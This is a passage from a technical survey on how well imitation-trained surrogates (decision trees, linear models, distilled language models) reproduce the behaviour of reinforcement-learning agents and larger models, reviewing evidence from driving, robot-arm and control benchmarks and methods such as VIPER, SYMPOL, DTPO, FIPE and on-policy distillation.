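In a simple car-racing game with images as input, agreement with the network on held-out images separated the useless surrogates from the good ones. The surrogates were kernel machines, which classify a new image by its similarity to stored examples. Those that agreed with the network on up to about 60% of the images were essentially unusable, while those with perfect agreement matched the network's score. But the car always started from the same place, and the held-out images came from the same few laps as the training images, so the surrogates rarely encountered anything new.

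Foster and colleagues tested trajectory distance on Walker2d, the simulated walking robot, with 500 recorded rollouts of 500 steps. They trained one surrogate with log loss and another with squared error, and at each checkpoint they compared average reward with held-out loss and an estimate of D². With log loss, both measures tracked reward closely. With squared error, D² still tracked reward well, but held-out loss was only somewhat informative, since several checkpoints had about the same loss and very different rewards. This is the most direct evidence for trajectory distance, but it comes from one task and one training run per loss, and again there are no correlation coefficients.

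### Evidence from driving

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest comparison of error formulas. Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to copy an automated driver in CARLA, a driving simulator. The automated driver knew the exact map and the position of every car and pedestrian, whereas the networks worked from camera images and controlled only the steering. The networks differed in depth, loss, regularization and amount of training data, which ranged from 0.2 to 80 hours. They tested each network at up to 11 points during training, first on recorded driving and then on 25 routes.

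The correlations below are between each measurement and the share of routes completed in a town and weather new to the networks. All are absolute values.

| Error formula | Recordings | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Forward camera, with noise added to the driver's steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Forward camera | 0.61 |
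| Share of frames with the wrong direction (left, straight or right) | Forward camera | 0.65 |
| Share of frames where the error exceeds a fixed fraction of the correct angle | Forward camera | 0.64 |

The biggest improvement came from better recordings. The two extra cameras pointed 30 degrees to either side, so their images resembled what a car would see after turning away from its lane. A network that steers correctly from these images can recover from such a turn. In effect, the images test a surrogate on some of the states that its own mistakes would lead to.

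The formulas that ignore the exact size of large errors did best. This is plausible because the correct steering angles are largest in sharp turns, where an error of a few degrees matters less than it does on a straight road. Weighting the error by the car's speed, or adding it up over several steps, did not help. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) mentions another formula that seems to do better than plain absolute error. It groups frames by steering angle, averages the error within each group, and then averages those results, so that rare sharp turns count as much as straight driving.

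The differences between 0.61 and 0.65 are not meaningful. Many of the data points are checkpoints of the same network, so they are not independent. Codevilla and colleagues also dropped the half of the models that each formula ranked worst before calculating its correlation, so the formulas were scored on different sets of models.

They also simulated an engineer's choice between networks. In 12 comparisons, each between two to four networks that differed in one design choice, choosing by squared error found the best driver six times, and choosing by the relative error in the last row of the table found it 10 times. Random choice would find it about four times.

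Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one crashed on every route and the other completed most of them. Both often deviated from the automated driver's steering. The one that crashed made a large, brief error in a turn, which barely affects the average error over hours of driving.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, from May 2026, compares newer measurements across published systems. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded human driving, takes a system's plan for the next four seconds and checks what would happen if the car followed it. The score is

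$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC stands for avoiding collisions, DAC for staying on the road, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Across eight systems, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score on Bench2Drive, where the systems control a simulated car on 220 short routes. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for collision avoidance alone, partly because all eight systems scored close to the maximum on collision avoidance.

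For seven systems with a plain distance error, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between that error and the driving score, but calculating it from the numbers printed in the paper gives about −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

The NAVSIM score probably predicts driving better than distance from the human's path does, because it is based on the consequences of a plan. It therefore measures driving quality rather than imitation, so a system that drives well but nothing like the recorded human would score highly.

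The paper's explanation for the exceptions is less convincing. SafeDrive, a cautious system, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which the paper attributes to penalties for driving too slowly. However, according to the paper, the version of Bench2Drive it used scores slow driving separately, and SafeDrive had the third-highest progress score of the eight systems. The driving scores vary by about 5 points from run to run, which could explain some of the smaller reversals but not SafeDrive's.

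*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason not to rely on the correlation of 0.90. It collects 269 ordinary turns at junctions from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives. On turns in NAVSIM, plans from four leading systems succeeded 86% to 95% of the time under a strict rule. When the same systems drove turns themselves in these simulators, they passed only 9% to 68%, depending on the system and simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100%.

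The NAVSIM score did not reliably rank the systems either. For five of the tested systems, including Gao and colleagues' own, the version that drove the turns also has a NAVSIM score. Based on the published figures, the rank correlations between that score and the share of turns passed were 0.6, −0.6 and −0.9 on the three simulators. Five systems are too few for firm conclusions, and most systems did best on the simulator their developers had used, but a measure that predicts results well on one driving test can still fail to predict them on another.

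The cause was small heading errors, which recordings of human driving rarely contain. Inside junctions, one system's plan strayed more than a set distance from the human path in 2% to 3% of frames when it started from the human's positions, and in 12% when it started from positions the system had reached itself. Rotating the car 4 degrees toward each system's weaker side at the entrance to a junction made three systems fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimeters caused one failure in 176 runs.

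Gao and colleagues then corrected the heading of each plan in the failed turns. The corrections were typically less than 2 degrees, but they fixed about half of the turns. Corrections of the same size in a random direction fixed almost none, although both kinds would count the same in an average error.

### Evidence from robot arms

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tested surrogates of a human operator on a real robot arm that had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The study covers 930 rollouts and 82 checkpoints from four types of model, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Cowling measured the error of each model's actions on 25 held-out demonstrations.

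Within each type of model, surrogates with lower error tended to have higher success, with rank correlations from −0.23 to −0.88. But the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well, and among models trained on the same demonstrations, error did not detectably predict which would do better. A researcher who compares surrogates trained on different amounts of data could easily mistake the effect of more data for evidence that error is a good predictor.

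Across model types, models with lower error tended to succeed less often. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, and the model with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Some of this is an artifact, because the study scored some models on predictions up to 100 steps ahead and others on only 24, and errors grow as models predict further ahead.

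The main reason was that some models never moved the arm. The model with the lowest error failed this way in 96% of rollouts, and SmolVLA did in 47%. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure because the operator always moved. Staying still may even improve a model's score on them, since many begin with a pause in which the correct action is to stay still. After Cowling removed these pauses from the training data, the worst model's success rate in matched comparisons rose from 5% to 49%, although its validation scores got slightly worse.

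Prediction error became a useful predictor of success once the arm had started to move. For SmolVLA, prediction error had a rank correlation of −0.81 with success among rollouts in which the arm started, but only −0.18 with how often the arm started. Cowling also cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that action error predicts success better if researchers calculate it only on the task-critical parts of a demonstration.

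A lower *training* loss can be misleading even about the quality of the actions. Three of Cowling's model types learn by repairing actions with added noise, and their loss measures the repair rather than the final action. Cowling analyzed full training runs for two of these types. Their loss on held-out demonstrations rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of their actions fell by up to 29%.

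Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, found a similar problem with far more rollouts, 1,000 per model. Their simulated arm had to move a chess king between two named squares, and it learned from demonstrations by a scripted program that succeeded in 93% of its attempts. With 100 demonstrations, the model with the lowest validation loss, reached after about 2,000 training updates, never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, but the success rate had risen to 10%.

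The error in the predicted movements fell steadily during training, but it did not distinguish good models from bad ones. After about 79,000 updates, it was between 22 and 24 millimeters for all five sizes of training set, while success ranged from 8% to 48%. However, Kripner and Straka measured the errors before a final phase in which they lowered the learning rate, and the success rates after it. This phase could raise success by up to 31 percentage points, so the comparison makes the error look less informative than it would if both were measured on the same model.

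Each of these robot studies covers only one task, and Cowling's robot worked in dimmer light than in the demonstrations. Their results are compatible with the moderate correlations that Codevilla and colleagues found across many networks. They suggest that an error measure can separate badly trained models from well-trained ones but help little in choosing among the well-trained ones.

### Equal returns do not prove equal behavior

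Similar returns, like low average error, don't guarantee that a surrogate behaves like the agent. Policies that behave differently can have the same return, as the swinging pendulum tree and its agent did. Even the average cost-weighted disagreement can be zero for a surrogate that often disagrees with the agent, because the moves that are better than the agent's cancel out the ones that are worse.

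Suppose an agent always scores 90. A surrogate that scores 100 in nine games out of ten and 0 in the tenth has the same average, but it sometimes fails completely, which the agent never does. Comparing the distributions of returns would reveal this difference, but not one that the reward ignores, such as the pendulum's swinging.

Real benchmark scores have the same weakness. In Gao and colleagues' tests, two driving systems both scored 0.46 on one simulator's standard benchmark, but one passed 51% of the turns there and the other 68%. Codevilla and colleagues compared three measures of driving quality and found a correlation of only 0.44 between the average share of the route completed and the distance driven between infractions. A surrogate can therefore match the agent on one of these measures but not the other.

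### What a surrogate study should report

A researcher who has the agent's network and a simulator can take almost all of these measurements, which is rarely possible when the agent is a person. The evidence supports reporting at least the following:

- The distribution of returns for the agent and the surrogate, with the number of rollouts and the types of failure. Ten rollouts leave an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points in a success rate, by Cowling's estimate, compared with about 3 for Kripner and Straka's 1,000 trials. Counting types of failure is also how Cowling discovered that the arm often never moved. For neural surrogates, the results should cover several checkpoints or averaged weights, since returns can swing widely between neighboring checkpoints.
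- Action agreement on the agent's states and, separately, on the surrogate's own. The driving system that strayed in 2% to 3% of frames from human positions and in 12% from its own would look four times better on the first set than on the second.
- The value lost at disagreements, with gains and losses kept apart. If this is too expensive, a random sample of disagreements is enough to show whether the surrogate makes many harmless mistakes or a few disastrous ones, like the network that crashed because of one brief error in a turn.
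- A comparison of whole rollouts. Trajectory distance has the best experimental support, from Foster and colleagues' walking robot, but it is informative only if the surrogate reproduces a fair share of rollouts in full. For cruder surrogates, a difference in state visits is more practical. None of the studies above tested it as a predictor, but it would expose the swinging pendulum, which the return does not. Anyone who reports KL divergence should give the sum over a rollout, or at least the number of steps.
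- Results from slightly altered starting states. When Gao and colleagues varied the start of a turn, most systems passed from some starts and failed from others on 23% to 41% of the turns, so a single start can make a surrogate look reliable by luck.
- Regression error, together with the states and the number of future steps that it covers. It is useful for detecting failed training runs, and Cowling found that the error of the final actions was a sound guide to when to stop training. It should not decide which of several well-trained surrogates behaves most like the agent.

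## How can a surrogate be trained to reproduce behavior?

Training the surrogate on states it reaches itself helps, as does giving more weight to the mistakes that lose the most reward. VIPER, an algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, does both. But because of this weighting, the decision tree it trains can score well and still differ from the agent wherever the difference loses little reward. Some later methods add a term for faithfulness to the agent, and others train a tree for reward without any agent to copy.

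### VIPER step by step

In each round of VIPER, as in DAgger, the latest tree plays, the agent labels the states that the tree reaches, and these join the data from earlier rounds. Unlike DAgger, VIPER then resamples the combined data with probabilities proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the loss from the worst action, and fits a decision tree to the sample with CART. After the last round, it keeps the tree that does best in validation.

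Resampling lets an unmodified tree-fitting program account for how much each mistake matters. Suppose the wrong push loses 1 point in 99 of 100 recorded cart-pole states and 390 points in the remaining one. That one state then makes up about 80% of the new dataset (390 out of 489), so the tree will probably choose the right push there. A state in which all actions are equally good has a weight of zero and disappears from the data.

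For the weighted version, Bastani and colleagues prove that the lost return is at most Tε_N plus a constant, without the factor u in DAgger's bound. The weights are part of ε_N, so a dangerous state raises the bound only if the surrogates visit it and the best available surrogate chooses the wrong action there. Like DAgger's guarantee, this bound doesn't extend to decision trees, so it covers the general method but not VIPER itself.

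The main test was Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The agent was a deep Q-network that played from screen images, while the trees received the position and motion of the ball and paddle as numbers. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 games each. Bastani and colleagues grew trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
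|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER also needs many more nodes to gain the last point, six times as many as for a score of 20. On HalfCheetah, a regression tree trained to copy another network earned 4,014 points to the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. Bastani and colleagues scored all these trees by reward and size, but they don't report how often the trees chose the same actions as the agent.

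### Does the resampling help?

Two groups have since compared VIPER with plain DAgger and found almost no difference. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that trees with the same number of nodes played Pong about equally well on average whether they were trained with or without resampling. On simple control tasks, resampling didn't even reduce the cost-weighted error it is designed to reduce.

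They suggest three possible reasons. The agents' Q-values may have been poor estimates, their trees could compare two variables in a single question, and they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. The last reason might explain much of the tenfold difference in size. Under a depth limit alone, CART can keep splitting until every leaf contains only one action. Resampling leaves out many low-weight states, so the tree has fewer cases to separate and may stop growing sooner. A limit on the number of leaves would remove that advantage.

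*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compared VIPER with a version of DAgger on trees of equal depth. In cart-pole, where the maximum score is 500, VIPER scored 457 at depth 5 and 480 at depth 8, while DAgger scored 446 and 476. In LunarLander, VIPER did slightly worse at both depths. Its clearest advantage was in Acrobot at depth 5, where it scored −77 and DAgger scored −97. Each split in these trees tested one variable, and the trees had a depth limit, so two of the three reasons above can't explain the result. But the paper doesn't report how many nodes VIPER's trees had, so the comparison doesn't test the original claim that VIPER reaches the same score with a smaller tree.

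They also cite a much lower cart-pole score for VIPER, 367 out of 500, from *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024). That score is weak evidence against VIPER because the deep Q-networks that the trees copied averaged only 306, so if anything the trees failed to match them by scoring too high. It also comes from only three training runs, with a standard error of 121.

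### Trees trained directly for reward

Training the tree itself with reinforcement learning can avoid errors from copying. But gradient methods need outputs that change gradually, and a small change to a tree's threshold usually has no effect on its actions but occasionally sends a state down another branch.

SYMPOL, a method from Marton and colleagues, trains a decision tree with gradient updates. Each split has an adjustable weight for every variable and tests the variable with the largest weight. The tree makes yes-or-no decisions when it acts, but the gradient calculation skips the rounding that produces them. The updates use PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. A change near the top of a tree can redirect many states at once, so SYMPOL steadily increases the amount of experience it collects between updates, up to 128-fold.

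The table compares average returns. The copied trees come from the network in the second column and have a maximum depth of 8.

| Task | Network | Copied tree | SYMPOL tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −75 | −80 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −150 | −57 |
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −854 | −323 |

SYMPOL's trees were also smaller, averaging about 50 nodes compared with 292. But they still scored about 300 points less than the network in LunarLander.

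Vos and Verwer's DTPO relies on ordinary regression trees. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, and then repeats the following steps 1,500 times:

1. Let the tree play 10,000 steps, and estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected.
2. In every visited state, shift the action probabilities slightly toward the actions that did better.
3. Fit a new regression tree to the shifted probabilities, and keep it if it improves the objective.

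Every tenth round, DTPO also tests a version of the tree that always takes the most probable action, and it returns the best of these versions at the end. Each new tree is in effect a surrogate of a slightly improved version of the last one. An older method, *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, instead adds tree-building actions to the task so that a neural network can learn them. Marton and colleagues say this makes the task harder to learn.

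These methods lose the connection to an existing agent. Vos and Verwer's results show this well because they include several tasks on which the deep Q-network performed badly. All trees had at most 16 leaves.

| Task | Deep Q-network | VIPER tree copied from it | DTPO tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a 3D grid with dangerous cells | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.30 |
| Catch an antelope on a small grid | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
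| Keep a computer network running | 4,840 | 4,843 | 5,412 |
| Cross a 12-by-12 frozen lake | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Pendulum with two actions | −154 | −207 | −628 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

DTPO's tree is the better choice for controlling the 3D grid. To study why the network never gets across, VIPER's tree is more useful because it at least fails as the network does, although equal returns don't prove that it fails for the same reason. VIPER also often got more reward than direct training when the network had found a good policy, as on the frozen lake.

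Marton and colleagues argue that training a tree directly guarantees that the explanation matches the learned policy. This is true, but only because the tree is itself the policy, so it does not explain any other agent.

A directly trained tree can still suggest what to look for in a network. In one of Marton and colleagues' tasks, the player had to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and the goal was always in the same corner. The tree followed the wall and avoided lava, but none of its rules depended on where the goal was. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the tree got stuck, and so did the less readable policies they had trained on the same task. Reading the tree helped them suspect the flaw, but they had to run the test to learn that the other policies shared it.

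### Adding faithfulness to the objective

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that VIPER optimizes for reward and doesn't explicitly model fidelity. The objection is only partly right, because VIPER's loss is zero wherever the tree agrees with the agent, so a perfect copy would minimize it. But it matters when the tree is too small to copy everything, because the loss doesn't penalize disagreements that don't reduce expected reward, however many there are.

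Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for differences from the return:

$$U_t(s) - \eta\left(\pi_{\text{agent}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{surrogate}}(a \mid s)\right)^2$$

U is the discounted return from step t onward, and η sets the weight given to faithfulness. Liu, Chen and Tan tested FIPE on three team battles in the video game StarCraft II. In one of them, VIPER's success rate at explaining the agent had fallen to about 40%. They report that FIPE played better and was more consistent with the agent than the methods they compared it with.

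The objective still includes the return, so it can reward unfaithful surrogates. With η = 1, the penalty for one decision is at most 1, so if the agent makes a mistake that loses 2 points, a surrogate that corrects it scores higher than one that copies it. A larger η reduces this problem, but the return term has no obvious use in a surrogate meant only as an explanation, except as a guide to which disagreements matter most.

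*Symbolic Policy Distillation for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) presents GM-DAGGER, a data-collection method like DAgger that also pursues both goals. Its geometric-mean loss is intended to preserve fidelity without lowering performance. The full system, SPID, adds symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits the data. The paper tests SPID in six environments on agents from five training algorithms and reports that it preserved both performance and fidelity better than the alternatives.

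Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, start from a bound on the difference in return. For rewards between 0 and 1, it reads:

$$J(\text{surrogate}) - J(\text{agent}) \ge A - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,D^2$$

A is the expected advantage of the surrogate's actions, calculated using the agent's values and the states the agent visits. It is negative if those actions are worse than the agent's. D is the largest total difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any one state. The second term is necessary because a surrogate that acts differently will visit different states, which A doesn't cover.

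The bound is almost useless as a guarantee for simple surrogates. With a discount factor of 0.99, D² is multiplied by 495,000, while the return can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.014, but D is 2 if two deterministic policies disagree in even one state.

Dispoto and colleagues use it as a guide to what the surrogate should optimize. Their algorithm, EXPLAIN, maximizes the advantage minus η times the squared difference between the surrogate's and the agent's action probabilities, where η is a small number they choose by hand. The first term gives more weight to mistakes that lose more reward, and the second keeps the surrogate close to the agent elsewhere. Unlike VIPER, EXPLAIN needs only recordings of the agent that include the Q-values of all actions in each state.

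Linear surrogates of deep Q-networks achieved a higher average return on an inverted pendulum, with less variation between runs, when an advantage term was added to plain imitation. The pendulum had 100 actions, and the force was 3 sin(x), with x running from 0 to 4π, so nearly every force could be produced by about four different actions. The advantage term treats these duplicates as equivalent, whereas plain imitation trains the surrogate to distinguish them. In Mountain Car with 50 actions, where small errors do less harm, imitation alone was enough.

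A third test used an agent that traded a financial instrument with no transaction costs. Standard importance scores suggested that most of the agent's inputs mattered. The linear surrogate relied mainly on two, the amounts on offer at the best buying and selling prices. It bought when buyers wanted more than sellers were offering, and sold when they wanted less. Dispoto and colleagues treat this as a pattern in the agent's behavior that the importance scores did not show. But their evidence is that the surrogate was profitable, and the advantage term would favor a profitable rule even if the agent's own rule were more complicated. Comparing the surrogate's trades with the agent's would be a better test.

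### A linear formula for each region

A different way to keep a surrogate readable is to divide the states into regions and use one linear formula in each. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* does this for agents with continuous actions, which come with a critic, a second network that estimates Q-values. Every region has a center, and each state belongs to the nearest one. The method works as follows:

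1. Record 100 episodes of the agent and fit one linear formula to all its actions.
2. In each region, take the states that lie far enough from the center, and have the critic estimate the value of the surrogate's action in each.
3. Select the states with the lowest values, group them into clusters, and make the cluster centers the centers of new regions.
4. Refit all the formulas and repeat.

The table shows averages over 20 runs, alongside a version that places new centers at random.

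| Task | Agent's return | Return with critic | Regions | Return with random centers | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, avoid a pit | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

The critic mostly reduces the number of regions the surrogate needs. It noticeably improved the return only on BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking robot, where the surrogate still lost more than a quarter of the agent's return.

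The selection rule in step 3 is a flawed measure of faithfulness. If the lander is about to crash, every action has a low value, so the method may add a region there even if the surrogate copies the agent exactly. Ranking states by the difference in value between the agent's action and the surrogate's would avoid this. The paper reports only returns, so the formulas' faithfulness remains untested.

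The formulas themselves can be easy to follow. In one Mountain Car run with three regions, the force near the bottom of the valley was

−1.846 × position + 39.945 × velocity − 1.567

For a car at rest at position −0.5, the formula gives −0.64, a push to the left. When the car comes back through position −0.6 with a velocity of 0.03, it gives +0.74, a push to the right. On the right-hand slope, the surrogate always pushes right with full force.

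*Hierarchical Support Vector State Partitioning For Distilling Black Box Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes a related method that separates the regions with linear boundaries. The paper reports 82.1% fewer regions than the Voronoi method and a return 2.8% above the original agent's. Fewer regions make the surrogate easier to read, but the higher return means it isn't an exact copy of the agent.

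### When the agent doesn't fit into a small surrogate

No training method can make a tree reproduce a complicated agent's behavior if the tree is too small to represent it. Kohler and colleagues' 64-node trees matched or beat their agents on six of eight Atari games, but no tree of that size could match the agent at Tennis or Walker2d.

The kind of test a tree can use matters as much as its number of nodes. Kohler and colleagues let their trees test the difference between two variables, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. Without such tests, no tree came close to the agents on the Atari games, even with many nodes. Suppose that an agent moves the paddle up whenever the ball is higher, and that both heights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tree that can compare the heights needs only one test, but a tree that tests one height at a time has to approximate the diagonal boundary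 with a staircase. With k optimally placed steps, it has 2k leaves and chooses the wrong action in 1/(4k) of states. An error of 1% therefore requires 50 leaves, and an error of 0.1% requires 500.

Node counts are only a rough guide to how readable a surrogate is, though the HalfCheetah tree, with 9,757 nodes, would be hard for most people to read. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no clear definition of interpretability for policies and that studies with human readers are costly.

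When a tree is too small to reproduce all of an agent's behavior, the training objective determines which part the tree leaves out. Suppose a tree is one leaf short and has to get one of two groups of states wrong. The first group makes up 30% of states, and a wrong action there loses 0.1 points. The second makes up 1% of states, and a wrong action there loses 100 points.

| Group the tree gets wrong | Action agreement | Average loss per decision |
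|---|---|---|
| The common, cheap one | 70% | 0.03 |
| The rare, expensive one | 99% | 1.00 |

Plain imitation selects the tree in the second row, which would mislead a reader about how the agent avoids disaster. The tree in the first row, selected by VIPER's weighting, would mislead them about what the agent usually does. *RGMDT*, a method for extracting trees from agents, can be used to limit the loss in return. It derives an upper bound on the gap in return between the agent and the best possible tree, and uses this bound to turn tree extraction into a problem of clustering observations and action values. But a tree with a small gap in return could still agree with the agent only 70% of the time, as in the first row.

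Another option is to explain only part of the agent's behavior at a time. A local surrogate, such as a linear formula fitted to samples around one state, can be both simple and accurate if the agent's policy is smooth there. It can't play a whole game, but we can still test it in control by starting a rollout inside the region, letting the surrogate act until the state leaves it, and then handing control back to the agent. By the performance difference lemma, any return lost compared with the agent comes entirely from the surrogate's choices inside the region.

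This works only if the region has a boundary. The Voronoi method doesn't provide one, because it assigns every state to the nearest center, even states far from any in the recordings. Setting a maximum distance from the recorded states would be a simple fix, though being close to them doesn't guarantee that the surrogate matches the agent.

Bastani and colleagues fitted a three-node tree with linear formulas in its leaves to a classical cart-pole controller. Using a close approximation of the physics, they proved that the tree returns the system to rest from any state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero. This region is smaller than the range of ordinary starting states, which extends to 0.05. The proof also concerns only the tree's stability and does not show whether the tree acts like the controller it was fitted to.

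Proving agreement would require checking the agent as well. Bastani and colleagues can calculate how far a state can change before a tree might choose a different action, which took under three seconds per state for their Pong tree. If the same calculation showed that the agent also chose the tree's action throughout some part of that range, the two policies would provably agree there. But neural networks are much harder to check. When Bastani and colleagues ran a verification tool on a Pong network at five states, four checks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and the fifth had not finished after an hour.

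## Do surrogates of language models show the same gap?

Surrogates of language models mostly show the same gap. Small copies of language models can go wrong on text they generated themselves. Replacing part of a model with a simplified version can change the model's output, even when the replacement closely fits the original's internal activations. Two models that give the same answers often depend on different sentences in the prompt. The clearest exception is a surrogate that starts from the same base model as the original.

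### Text as state, tokens as actions

A language model is a policy whose state is the prompt plus the text so far, and whose action is the next token. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model appends each chosen token to the text and feeds the result back in, so a surrogate's mistakes become part of its own input. If a surrogate working out 17 × 6 + 5 writes 112 for the product instead of 102, every later token depends on a number that the original would probably not have written. Researchers who work on text call this form of distribution shift exposure bias.

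In plain text generation, the next state is always the old text plus one token, so no outside environment amplifies or damps a deviation. Whether a mistake grows depends only on how the surrogate continues the text. The surrogate can even write that the last step was wrong and correct it, if it has learned to.

Sampling also makes text different from most of the control tasks above. Programs usually draw the next token at random from the model's probabilities, so the original model can write different texts from the same prompt. As with the agent that steers around a rock, action agreement then undervalues an exact copy, and comparing probabilities makes more sense. By the chain rule, a KL divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, which is too large for a useful guarantee about the whole text.

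*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst-case bound on the distance between the two models' distributions over texts. The bound grows with the square of the text's length, which is looser than necessary for this distance, because the chance that the models disagree at least once grows at most in proportion to length. Quadratic growth applies to the expected number of mistakes in the text.

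### The surrogate writes and the original scores

Engineers shrink language models by distillation, training a smaller model (the student) to match the outputs of the original (the teacher). The older method trains the student on fixed text written by people or by the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* identifies compounding error as the drawback of this method.

On-policy distillation changes who writes the training text:

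1. Give the surrogate a prompt and let it write an answer.
2. Run the original over this answer and record its probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Adjust the surrogate so that its own probabilities move closer to these.
4. Repeat with new answers from the updated surrogate.

This is the idea behind DAgger, as Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, point out. Their loss for a prompt x is

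$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{surrogate}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|} D\left(p_{\text{agent}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\,\|\,p_{\text{surrogate}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\right)\right]$$

where y is the surrogate's answer, |y| is its length in tokens, and D is a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, such as KL divergence. The training treats the answers as given, so it ignores the fact that any change to the surrogate also changes what it will write.

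Agarwal and colleagues used a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters as the original and three T5 models as surrogates, which were 3.8, 12 and 38 times smaller. All the surrogates had already learned the task from examples. Averaged over the three sizes, on-policy distillation improved them 2.1 times as much as ordinary distillation in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in grade-school arithmetic problems. In summarization, on-policy distillation with 5% of the articles and no human summaries did better than distillation on fixed text with the whole dataset. In arithmetic, once the surrogate generated more than 25% of the training text, accuracy generally rose with that share. The advantage was much smaller for general instruction-following, at one or two percentage points on two collections of exam questions and reasoning tasks.

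These scores compare the surrogate's summaries and translations with human ones, and its arithmetic answers with the correct ones, so they don't measure whether it behaves like the original. When Agarwal and colleagues added a reward for factual consistency, one surrogate's summaries became more consistent with the articles than the original's were, which made it a better replacement even though it copied the original less faithfully.

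The choice of D also affects behavior when the surrogate is too small to match the original. Suppose the original gives two good tokens a probability of 49.5% each and a bad one 1%, and that only two surrogates are available:

| | First good token | Second good token | Bad token | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Broad surrogate | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
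| Narrow surrogate | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL averages over the original's choices, so it heavily penalizes the narrow surrogate for almost never using the second token. Reverse KL averages over the surrogate's choices, so it penalizes the broad one for writing the bad token so often. In Agarwal and colleagues' summarization tests, measures closer to reverse KL often gave better but less varied text, especially when sampling was very random. The narrow surrogate would get a higher quality score, even though the original uses both good tokens equally often.

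### Does the surrogate have to write its own training text?

On-policy distillation has since become common. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among recent models whose developers report using it or a similar method. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies it to copies of a model that store each weight in very few bits, which can weaken their reasoning. *DistillLens* (2026) also found that on-policy methods gave better results than training on fixed text but usually trained more slowly.

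However, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that carefully tuned training on the originals' text recovers the abilities of several expert models about as well as on-policy distillation. It also cites earlier evidence that training on fixed text can match an expert when both models start from the same base model. This fits the theory of Foster and colleagues, in which behavior cloning avoids quadratic error growth if the surrogate can represent the agent exactly. A surrogate with the same architecture and starting weights as its original nearly meets that condition, while a T5 model 38 times smaller than its original does not, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

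On-policy distillation also depends on how well the original continues text that it would not have written. In the arithmetic example, the original has to predict the next token after "17 × 6 = 112". If it adds 5 to get 117, it teaches the surrogate to carry the mistake forward. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) found that originals that were good at solving problems by themselves did not always give reliable guidance on a surrogate's text. Its remedy is to first train the original to continue the surrogate's unfinished answers, with rewards for solving the problem, and then distill. This may produce a better surrogate, but it is a surrogate of a modified original.

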